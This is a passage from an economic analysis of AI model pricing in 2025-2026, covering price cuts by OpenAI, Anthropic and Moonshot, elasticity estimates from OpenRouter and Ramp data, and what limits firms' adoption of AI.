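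| 21 August | OpenAI starts a promotion on Sol | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol $2 / $10 |
| 24 October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 | Astra $8 / $40; Sol $2 / $10 |

OpenAI's discount and the K3 weights were both released on 27 July, and the records don't show which came first. The order matters little, because Moonshot had announced the date on 16 July and the download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), had a public countdown. OpenAI had eleven days to plan a discount for the day outside hosts could start selling K3.

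The cuts do not look like a response to K3, however. K3's natural competitor was Sol, and OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged on 30 July. OpenAI made its deepest cut to Luna, which already cost well under half as much as K3 and competed most closely with other cheap models. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* named Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and The Indian Express named Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as an example of the Chinese pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

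Better evidence for an effect of K3 came in August. On 17 August, Sol went on sale at half price through OpenRouter and the software company Vercel (Zheng, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*). This brought Sol to $2.50 for input, slightly below K3, and $15 for output, the same as K3. Four days later, OpenAI itself cut Sol to $4 and $20 until at least 21 November (AWS, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*). But half price is a common promotion, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 in late July, so the match with K3 may be a coincidence.

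### Efficiency, margins and share listings

OpenAI gave a different reason for the July cuts in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), saying it was passing on savings from more efficient models and software. It credited Sol with code rewrites that helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and with experiments that made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they reduce costs by about 30 per cent (0.8/1.15 ≈ 0.70). That would cover Terra's 20 per cent price cut but not Luna's 80 per cent cut.

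OpenAI mentioned other improvements without giving figures, so the true saving may be larger. But such improvements should have made all three models cheaper to serve, and OpenAI cut one price by 80 per cent, another by 20 per cent and the third not at all. Most likely, OpenAI accepted lower margins where customers had cheap alternatives. The temporary discounts are even harder to attribute to efficiency, since a model does not become more expensive to serve when a promotion ends.

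OpenAI also claimed that at its new price, Luna performed about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at 6 per cent of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, close to the 13-fold average that Emberson and Roodman found. At its launch price, which was five times higher, Luna would have cost about 30 per cent as much as the older models, only about a 3-fold fall. OpenAI chose the comparison and may have picked one that favours Luna. Still, Luna seems to have been expensive for its time at launch, and OpenAI would probably have had to cut its price soon even without K3.

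Competition with Anthropic is at least as good an explanation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in second-quarter revenue, by $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion. A company that has fallen behind has more to gain from taking customers than from protecting its margins. The discounts raised Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and about three quarters of the gain came from other developers' models. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that, among some 120,000 companies on OpenRouter that used OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to roughly the same as OpenAI's by September.

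Both companies had also filed confidentially for share listings by June, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Plans Steep AI Price Cuts to Beat Anthropic*. A planned listing can push prices either way, because investors want both growth and profits. In mid-September Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, which gave the company less reason to protect its short-term margins. Anthropic was still aiming to list in November. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 in the week of Anthropic's listing and undercut Anthropic's prices, according to Higgins in IT Brew. The timing looks deliberate, though no one at OpenAI has said so.

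### From same-day releases to GPT-6.2

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5, and that OpenAI set its new prices at half the GPT-5.6 promotional rate. Both companies said they were passing on efficiency savings. xAI had launched Grok 4.7 the day before as a model with good performance for its price, but Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, observed that most of its price advantage was gone within 24 hours. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have built and tested a model in a day, so their releases were not responses to Grok or to each other, although Anthropic and OpenAI may each have known roughly what the other was planning.

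A month later, OpenAI's pricing seems to have influenced Moonshot's in turn. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reports that Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3, exactly matching the price of GPT-6 Sol. Moonshot compared the model with more expensive ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it reported 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 58.2 for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Opus 5.5, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If those results hold up in general use, K3.1 Pro offered flagship performance at a fifth of Astra's price. But a customer content with GPT-6 Sol would have saved nothing per token by switching.

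OpenAI's November prices are consistent with this. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20 per cent less than the previous version, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed at $2 and $10. OpenAI thus cut the price that K3.1 Pro had undercut and kept the price that K3.1 Pro had only matched. This would be expected if K3.1 Pro had influenced OpenAI, but also if OpenAI was aiming at Anthropic's more expensive models.

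### Prices that held or rose

Developers raised the prices of their best models for most of this period, despite several years of cheap releases. OpenAI's flagship cost $10 per million output tokens in August 2025 (GPT-5), $30 the following April (GPT-5.5) and $50 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), before falling to $40 with GPT-6.2. The investor Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, twice as much as Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Each of these models was better than the one before, so the price of a fixed capability could still fall.

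The average price also rose in China, where the earlier price war had been fiercest. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that the average price of tokens from Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Models launched abroad in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan on the same basis, according to Global Times (2026), a state-owned newspaper. The cuts of 2024 therefore did not keep Chinese prices down permanently, but customers did not necessarily pay more for the same ability, because the average also rises when better and more expensive models, such as K3, enter the market.

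Shortages of computing power also help prices hold. A seller whose chips are fully occupied gains little from a price cut, because it cannot serve the extra customers. Anthropic was in this position in the spring of 2026, when demand for its coding tool caused frequent outages. Hao Yang, head of AI at the software company Splunk, told Higgins in November that the whole industry was still short of supply rather than demand. A cheap release will lower prices less in such a market than in one with idle chips.

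### Did release dates move as well?

There is much less evidence that cheap releases change when rivals bring out new models. Altman's promise after R1 is the clearest statement of intent, but OpenAI had already announced the launch that followed it. The day after Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model indefinitely, and Altman said the model needed more safety tests.

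In 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the American government had asked it to, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by Willison. The model went on general sale before K3 appeared. Google delayed a Gemini model at about the time of K3's launch because of performance problems. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, during the price war, because the model often ignored instructions. It released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the next day at its annual developer conference, so the date was probably fixed well in advance. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), only two days after K3.1 Pro, which is too soon for a response.

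Companies rarely publish their internal schedules, so they could have moved a launch by a week or two without outsiders noticing. A shift of several months would be harder to hide, and none of these cases shows one. Price cuts, however, do seem to be coming sooner. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that they often arrive months after a launch. OpenAI waited eight weeks before cutting the price of o3 in 2025 and only three before cutting Luna's.

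## Does a lower price lead to more use?

Price cuts like those of 2026 increase AI use, but probably by less than enthusiasts claim. The best short-run estimates suggest that when prices fall across the whole market, total use rises roughly in proportion or by less, so total spending does not grow. The increase is probably larger over a year or more, though nobody has separated it from the effect of better models. A single developer can multiply the use of its own models by cutting their price, as OpenAI did that summer, but much of the added use seems to be taken from rivals.

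### Elasticity and the Jevons effect

Price elasticity, the percentage rise in use for each one per cent fall in price, has the formula

ε = −(d ln *Q*)/(d ln *P*),

where *Q* is the number of tokens and *P* their price. (Economists often leave out the minus sign in front, so an elasticity of −1.1 in their papers is 1.1 here.) For a large change between two dates, the formula becomes

ε = ln(*Q*<sub>2</sub>/*Q*<sub>1</sub>)/ln(*P*<sub>1</sub>/*P*<sub>2</sub>).

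Suppose the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises by 41 per cent and spending falls by 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, use doubles and spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and spending grows by 41 per cent.

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power would find new uses. In AI, computing power takes the place of coal. If a new design halves the computing needed per token and the price halves with it, total computing rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens, which requires an elasticity above 1. When the price equals the cost of serving, spending rises under the same condition.

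If a developer cuts its price by accepting a lower margin, each token still requires as much hardware, so any increase in use takes more computing power, even if revenue falls. OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 probably combined efficiency gains with lower margins, so demand for chips could rise even if spending on its models stayed flat.

Jevons's argument became popular in the industry after DeepSeek released R1. When Nvidia's shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella responded, "Jevons paradox strikes again!", according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that an economist used the same idea to explain why spending on language models had risen although the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023. But models also became much better in those years, so customers would have wanted more of them even at the old price.

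Elasticity also depends on whose price falls. Suppose ten companies host the same open model, and one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent. Its token sales might double as customers move from the other nine, which gives an elasticity of almost 7, while total use of the model hardly changes. Elasticity is therefore higher for one host than for the model, and higher for the model than for the whole market. The effect of a cheap release on deployment depends mainly on the market elasticity, which is the hardest to measure.

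How much use rises after a price cut also depends on how long companies have had to adjust. Within a few days, a company can run its existing software more often or give it longer documents. Within a year, it can build products that would have been too expensive before.

### Comparing hosts of the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful estimate. It combines daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter with records of companies' purchases from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent use. Azure probably has more large, established customers but offers fewer models.

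Comparing cheap models with expensive ones gives a misleading answer, because better models usually cost more and also attract more use. A comparison that ignores differences in quality gives an elasticity of only 0.55. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also described total demand as inelastic, but the evidence it cited, the heavy use of expensive models, has the same weakness.

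Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing different hosts of the same open model on the same day. A good review or a new rival should affect all of the model's hosts alike, so it shouldn't distort the comparison. They also controlled for each host's usual popularity, its speed and the length of text it accepts. Across 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 per cent range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

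This figure includes customers who only switched hosts, so the market elasticity should be lower, though Demirer and colleagues could not say by how much. They concluded that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely. OpenRouter's own software often chooses the host, partly by price, so some of the measured response reflects a routing rule instead of a customer's decision. The elasticity is also oddly low for sellers of nearly identical products. Perhaps many customers choose a host once and rarely look again, in which case day-to-day measurements would miss much of the response over a year.

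*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, reached a similar figure with a different method. Lisk used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed in that period, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its budget models. The average price of a product could then change when a new model joined it or when customers moved between its models. To separate the effect of price from other influences on demand, Lisk predicted prices from the number and quality of competing models.

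The resulting elasticity was 0.78, but it depends on the assumed size of the market beyond OpenRouter. Lisk's main estimate assumes that the whole market is twice the use observed there. If it is 1.5 times as large, the elasticity becomes 1.10, and at 2.5 times it becomes 1.21. At three times, the method gives the implausible result that higher prices increase demand. The thesis therefore supports an elasticity near 1 for a group of models, but doesn't show whether it is above or below 1. For the market as a whole, the elasticity should again be lower.

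### What happens when a new model arrives

A cheap new model may affect use differently from a discount on an existing one, so Demirer and colleagues also compared the use of popular models in the 20 days before and after several major launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet took customers from Claude 3.7 in the same way. On Azure, the share of companies using the two most popular older models dropped as soon as GPT-4o appeared.

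Cheaper models seemed instead to add to total use without taking much from other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and inexpensive but behind the frontier, followed this pattern, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clearest case was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, which won a very large share within a week while its main competitors continued on their earlier trends. Its price was unusually low even for a cheap model, because xAI subsidised it and the coding app Roo Code offered it for free.

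These cases suggest that low prices bring in new work more often than better performance does, but the evidence is weak because Demirer and colleagues chose launches that had succeeded. A large app that joined OpenRouter in the same week as a launch would also look like new demand. Only the launch of Grok Code Fast 1 caused an unusual rise in total tokens. The total was growing so fast that even a popular model's effect was small by comparison.

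A 20-day window also captures quick reactions better than slow ones. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that customers take up new models rapidly and that use settles within weeks. But many companies rarely change suppliers. In a typical month, more than half of the companies on Azure used only one model, and most of those with several used one for over 90 per cent of their work.

When capability gets cheaper, customers may buy better models rather than more tokens. During 2025, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly constant at about $1 per million input tokens, while the median capability score of the tokens they bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44. According to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, companies were using lower prices to buy better AI as well as cheaper AI. Token counts would not measure the benefit of better AI.

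### The share of open and Chinese models

Price alone does not decide which models people use. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. They write that open models consistently had less than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, but in their weekly data the share rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. Even at the peak, most tokens went to the more expensive closed models. Customers may have found closed models better in ways that benchmarks miss, or valued a familiar brand, stronger privacy or customer support.

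Lisk found a similar division between open and closed products. When an open product's price fell by 10 per cent, use of a typical closed product fell by less than 0.1 per cent, while use of another open product fell by about 15 times as much. This fits the pattern described in the previous section, where developers of closed models mostly left their flagship prices alone in response to cheap open models.

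The division weakened considerably in 2026. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by OpenRouter's head of insights, Walker, reports that by late September open models had about 60 per cent of the platform's weekly tokens but only 26 per cent of the spending. The average closed-model token therefore cost about 4.3 times as much as the average open-model token. Open models were already about 90 per cent cheaper in 2025, so the discount alone cannot explain why their share more than doubled. Better open models and growth in simple, repetitive work that does not need a frontier model probably mattered more.

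Models built by Chinese companies accounted for about two thirds of the open-model tokens, or roughly 40 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. US-headquartered hosting companies served 44 per cent of the tokens on Chinese-built models, so the developer of a Chinese model did not necessarily process its tokens or get paid for them.

American businesses as a whole use such models much less. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' spending, found that only 3.6 per cent of businesses on its platform, and 6.4 per cent of those that spend money on AI, used open models (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). These figures are probably too high, because Ramp counted every customer of marketplaces like OpenRouter, which also sell closed models, as a user of open models. But the figures may also miss businesses that unknowingly use a Chinese model inside software bought from another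 company.

### OpenAI's discounts of July and August 2026

OpenAI's temporary discounts on OpenRouter came closer to an experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra were half price there for 19 days from 27 July. OpenAI also cut their list prices on 30 July, and with both reductions Luna cost 90 per cent less than at launch and Terra 60 per cent less. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price throughout, so it provides a comparison.

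OpenRouter compared average daily token use during the discounts with use from 8 to 26 July. It rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 1.11-fold for Sol. The table gives the implied spending and elasticity, assuming the full discounts applied throughout.

| | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Price as a share of the launch price | 10% | 40% |
| Tokens, multiple of earlier use | 13.8 | 5.6 |
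| Spending, multiple of earlier spending | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| Elasticity | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Elasticity after removing growth equal to Sol's | 1.09 | 1.77 |

For the first three of the 19 days, Luna's price was only half off, so its average discount was smaller than the table assumes. If customers had used Luna equally every day, its average price would have been about 84 per cent below launch, spending would have risen 2.3-fold and the elasticity would be 1.4. The true values probably lie between these and the table's, because customers likely used Luna more once the price fell further. The same correction barely changes Terra's figures.

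Spending rose in both cases, so demand for these two models was elastic. But OpenAI had to process almost 14 times as many Luna tokens for perhaps one and a half to two times the revenue. A discount on one developer's models at one marketplace is also weak evidence about the whole market. Some buyers may have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's own API, where the extra half-price discount did not apply. Others may have done work early that was planned for later.

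Most of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from rival companies, as the previous section noted. But we can't tell from this how much of their use was new. Market shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a model that creates entirely new demand still lowers everyone else's share.

OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled, while most other developers' volumes rose slightly and Anthropic's did not grow. Together with the market shares, these volumes imply that total tokens on OpenRouter rose by roughly a tenth between the two periods. At the marketplace's average growth rate since January 2025, they would have risen by nearly a fifth. Growth is uneven, and August may be a slow month, but there is no sign that the discounts made total use grow faster than usual. Most of the growth in Luna and Terra's use would probably have gone to other models without the discounts.

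Some of the new use lasted. Of the more than 100,000 customers OpenRouter counted as having tried the discounted models, 32 per cent still used Terra or Luna in the six days after the offer ended, and 18 per cent used them at least as much as before. Total daily tokens for the two models were 38 per cent higher than during the discount, so the customers who stayed must have been much larger than the typical customer.

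Yet both prices had doubled from their lowest level when the offer ended. Purchases still rose, probably because companies had needed a few weeks to test the models and move work to them, and both models still cost less than at launch. A temporary discount can therefore have a lasting effect by persuading customers to try a model. A day-to-day elasticity would not capture this effect, and for those days it would suggest that customers buy more when the price goes up.

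### Tokens up 44-fold in 2026

Figures for the whole marketplace look like much stronger evidence for a Jevons effect. Token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold in 2026 through late November, while spending grew 7.6-fold, according to MarketWatch figures relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026). The average price therefore fell by 83 per cent. The reported elasticity dropped from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 so far in the fourth. Over the year as a whole, the formula gives ln(44)/ln(44/7.6) ≈ 2.2.

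None of these numbers measures how customers respond to price, because demand for tokens was growing for other reasons. Software agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, overtook people as the main source of OpenRouter's tokens on 6 February, according to Walker. An agent may read the same files dozens of times to finish one job. As agents became more capable, companies would have bought more tokens even if prices had stayed the same.

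Under the formula, all of this growth counts as a response to price, and the error is largest when the price hardly moves. Suppose better agents double demand every quarter whatever the price, and the true elasticity is 1 throughout. If the price falls by 15 per cent in one quarter, use rises 2.35-fold and the measured elasticity is 5.3. If the price falls by 70 per cent in the next quarter, use rises 6.7-fold and the measured elasticity is 1.6.

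Something like this may have happened in 2026. OpenRouter's average price had fallen by only about 15 per cent by the end of March, according to YipitData, so most of the year's decline came later. Slower growth of agents would also have lowered the measured elasticity. The drop in elasticity from 5.5 to 1.2 is therefore poor evidence that customers became less sensitive to price.

The average price depends partly on what customers choose to buy. A company might buy 10 million tokens at $5 per million, then add a routine task that uses 90 million tokens from a model costing $0.50 per million. Its token use would grow tenfold, its spending would rise from $50 to $95, and its average price would fall by 81 per cent. The formula would give an elasticity of 1.4 even though no seller had changed a price.

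Agents can also lower the average price through caching. The seller stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less when the customer sends it again. YipitData lists caching, the move to cheaper models and actual price cuts as causes of the falling average. More work by agents can therefore both raise the number of tokens and lower their average price.

The problem is more obvious over a longer period. Walker reports that OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. Weekly spending therefore rose about 60-fold, and the formula gives an elasticity of 3.4. If that were right, a 10 per cent price cut would increase use by more than 40 per cent. The comparison of hosts, which should overstate the market response, implies an increase of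 about 12 per cent.

### What businesses on Ramp spent

Ramp's customers use fewer open models than OpenRouter's and pay much more per token. Ramp reported that its customers paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in early September 2026, down 41 per cent from a peak of $1.15 in March. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall to price cuts by developers and customers choosing cheaper models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all employees. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent.

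Spending on tokens rose by 42 per cent in July but only 1.5 per cent across August and September, even though use kept growing (UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, citing TechCrunch). In November Ramp's co-chief executive Eric Glyman said that over the previous two months "Jevons paradox broke." He suggested that models had become good enough for much of the work businesses give them, so that a better or cheaper model no longer led to much more use. He added that this might not be permanent.

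Spending growth slowed in October, to 1.65 per cent over September, while the average price fell by 21 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If both figures cover the same month, token use rose by about 29 per cent and the measured elasticity was 1.07. The monthly figures also depend on the dates chosen, since Ramp found that spending rose by 8.9 per cent between 23 September and 23 October.

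The top 1 per cent of companies by spending account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers spend on tokens. In August, their spending per employee fell by 9.7 per cent, from $7,976 to $7,205 a month. A fall of that size would by itself reduce total token spending by about 8 per cent. The median company spends only $12 to $15 per employee a month, so even rapid growth there would offset little of the fall. Ramp warned that the figure for the top group is volatile and that many engineers take holidays in August.

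Ramp's economists also tested whether agents were working without people. Such agents would run every day of the week, so as they spread, Sunday's share of token use should rise towards one seventh, or 14 per cent. It fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Agents could still use most of the tokens, as OpenRouter found, because an employee can start an agent on Monday morning and check its work that afternoon. But the low Sunday share suggests that most business use still depends on employees' working hours, which cheaper tokens do not extend.

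## What else limits how fast organisations adopt AI?

For most organisations, the fee for the model is a small part of what AI costs. They usually spend more on checking its output, connecting it to their existing systems and correcting its mistakes, and a cheaper model doesn't directly change any of these costs. A tenfold price cut can therefore leave the share of firms using AI almost unchanged, even if it makes a few tasks that use many tokens affordable for the first time. Surveys of American firms are consistent with this. They show no jump in adoption after R1, and the acceleration in the summer of 2026 began before K3 came out.

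### What a tenfold price cut does to two tasks

Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to 10,000 customer letters a month. Each reply takes 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which together cost $0.05 at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price. An employee on $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each draft. Connecting the model to the insurer's systems cost $120,000, or $0.50 a letter when spread over two years. One reply in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $40 to fix.

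Now suppose a software company uses an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the same files many times, and uses 6 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens in total. At the same price, and without any discount for repeated text, the tokens cost $36. A programmer on $60 an hour then spends ten minutes checking the result. The table shows both tasks before and after the price of tokens falls tenfold.

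| Cost per task | Letter, before | Letter, after | Bug fix, before | Bug fix, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's fee | $0.05 | $0.005 | $36.00 | $3.60 |
| Checking | $1.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Integration | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Errors | $0.40 | $0.40 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $1.95 | $1.905 | $50.00 | $17.60 |

The insurer's total cost falls by 2 per cent. Halving the time spent checking would save it 11 times as much. The software company's cost falls by 65 per cent, which could easily change its decision. If a programmer would need 45 minutes to fix the bug, at a cost of $45, the agent was more expensive than the programmer before the price cut and is much cheaper afterwards.

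If token fees make up a share *s* of the total cost and the price of tokens falls by a factor of *r*, the total falls by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*r*). Even free tokens could not reduce the total by more than *s*.

Many small firms spend so little on AI that a price cut hardly matters to them. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had completed the bank's training programme. Of those using AI, 73 per cent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, and only 18 per cent used agents. The median company on Ramp spends at most $15 per employee a month on tokens, so a tenfold price cut would save it at most $13.50 per employee, less than the insurance employee earns in half an hour. Fewer companies have tasks like the bug fix, but they buy most of the tokens. A cheap release can therefore increase token sales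 without bringing in many new firms.

### The obstacles firms report

Few firms with no plans to use AI mentioned cost when the US Census Bureau asked for their reasons. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63 per cent of such firms in North Carolina said AI did not apply to their work. About 22 per cent cited a lack of knowledge, a similar share cited privacy or security, and 7 per cent cited cost. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that cost had delayed or prevented adoption at 7 to 14 per cent of firms, depending on their size. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common reasons for not adopting AI were no identified need for it and limited skills.

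These answers may understate the importance of price. A plumbing firm may see no use for AI because nobody has built a suitable product for plumbers, and cheaper tokens could persuade a software company to build one. Building it would take time, so the effect would not show up in the weeks after a release.

Reliability matters more to firms that have a use in mind. In a YouGov survey of small British businesses that use software, 65 per cent named reliability and accuracy as a main barrier to adopting AI. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time. Cheap tokens let the agent try several times, but this can help only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Software tests can often do this for code, but a person usually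 has to check a reply to a customer.

In the same survey, 51 per cent named data security and privacy. A company that uses DeepSeek's own API sends its data to a Chinese company's servers, and several governments objected to this in early 2025. Australia and Canada barred DeepSeek from government devices, Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Most of these measures still allowed private companies to run the open weights on their own hardware, which keeps the data in-house but requires suitable equipment and staff.

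Buying procedures also reduce the value of a low price that arrives early. A large organisation typically puts a new supplier through legal and security reviews before signing a contract. If the reviews take six months and the new supplier's price is nine months ahead of trend, the organisation gets that price only three months sooner than if it had waited for its existing supplier to match it.

The supply of chips and electricity limits total use. Demand can jump within days of a price cut, but a new data centre takes a year or more to build and may wait longer for a grid connection. A price cut eases the shortage only if it comes from greater efficiency. Chinese developers may also need two governments' permission to buy the chips they want. Capacity's *DeepSeek one year on* (2026) cites a report that China had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia H200 chips, after the United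 States cleared their export in January.

### The lesson of the electric motor

The economist Paul David gave the best-known historical example of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half of it until the early 1920s.

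In a steam-powered factory, belts from a long rotating shaft drove the machines, so every machine had to stand near the shaft. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and replacing a factory that still worked was rarely profitable. Price also mattered. David found that electrification sped up after 1914–17, when electricity became much cheaper relative to other goods, but firms still had to rebuild to take full advantage of it.

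The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products as separate stages. In their view, adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a cheap model gives companies a better component for their products but does little to speed up adoption, the slowest stage.

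One objection is that software needs no new building, since anyone with a browser can use a chatbot and suppliers can add AI to programs that a company already runs. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, compared with about 20 per cent for the internet after two years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people used generative AI for only a small fraction of their working hours, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a personal computer did.

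Later surveys partly support both sides. Firms have taken up AI quickly, but they seem to be reorganising work around it slowly, as factories did with electricity. The ONS found that the share of British firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from about 12 per cent in late 2023 to 35 per cent in June 2026, much faster than factories electrified. But only 10 per cent of the firms using AI said they used it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies each used had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

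Reorganisation could be faster this time for two reasons. First, Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use is higher among younger firms, which have fewer old procedures to replace. David found a similar pattern in electrification, where growing industries switched first because they were building new plants anyway. Second, AI agents can do some of the integration work. If a coding agent halved the insurer's $120,000 set-up cost, the insurer would save $0.25 a letter, more than five times what it saves from the tenfold price cut.

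### Did adoption jump after R1 or K3?

If a cheap release brought many new firms to AI, regular surveys should show it. The best one for this purpose is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI.

R1 had no visible effect on the share of firms using AI. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025) puts that share at about 7 per cent in early 2025 and describes a steady rise. According to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, the share grew by 68 per cent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, but growth slowed in the second quarter, when a delayed effect of R1 might have appeared. At the start of the year about 9 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were. R1 therefore doesn't seem to have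 brought in many firms that weren't already planning to use AI. This evidence is not very strong, because firms have not always predicted their own AI use well. TechInformed reports that adoption was at first lower than firms expected, then higher, and closely matched their expectations only by late 2025.

Other well-known figures are less useful for dating a change. McKinsey's *The state of AI* surveys found that 78 per cent of respondents' organisations used AI in mid-2024 and 88 per cent a year later, but annual surveys can't show whether adoption changed in January or in some other month. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 500 million at the end of March. Growth was fast after R1, but the March figure came just after OpenAI launched a very popular image generator. The count also includes private use and covers only one company's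 product.

The summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the Census results for all American employers. The Census Bureau divides its sample into six groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks, so an average of six successive rounds covers the whole sample once. K3 went on sale four days after the third round in the table below ended.

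| Two-week periods ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise from previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – |
| 8 February to 19 April | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| 3 May to 12 July | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| 26 July to 4 October | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

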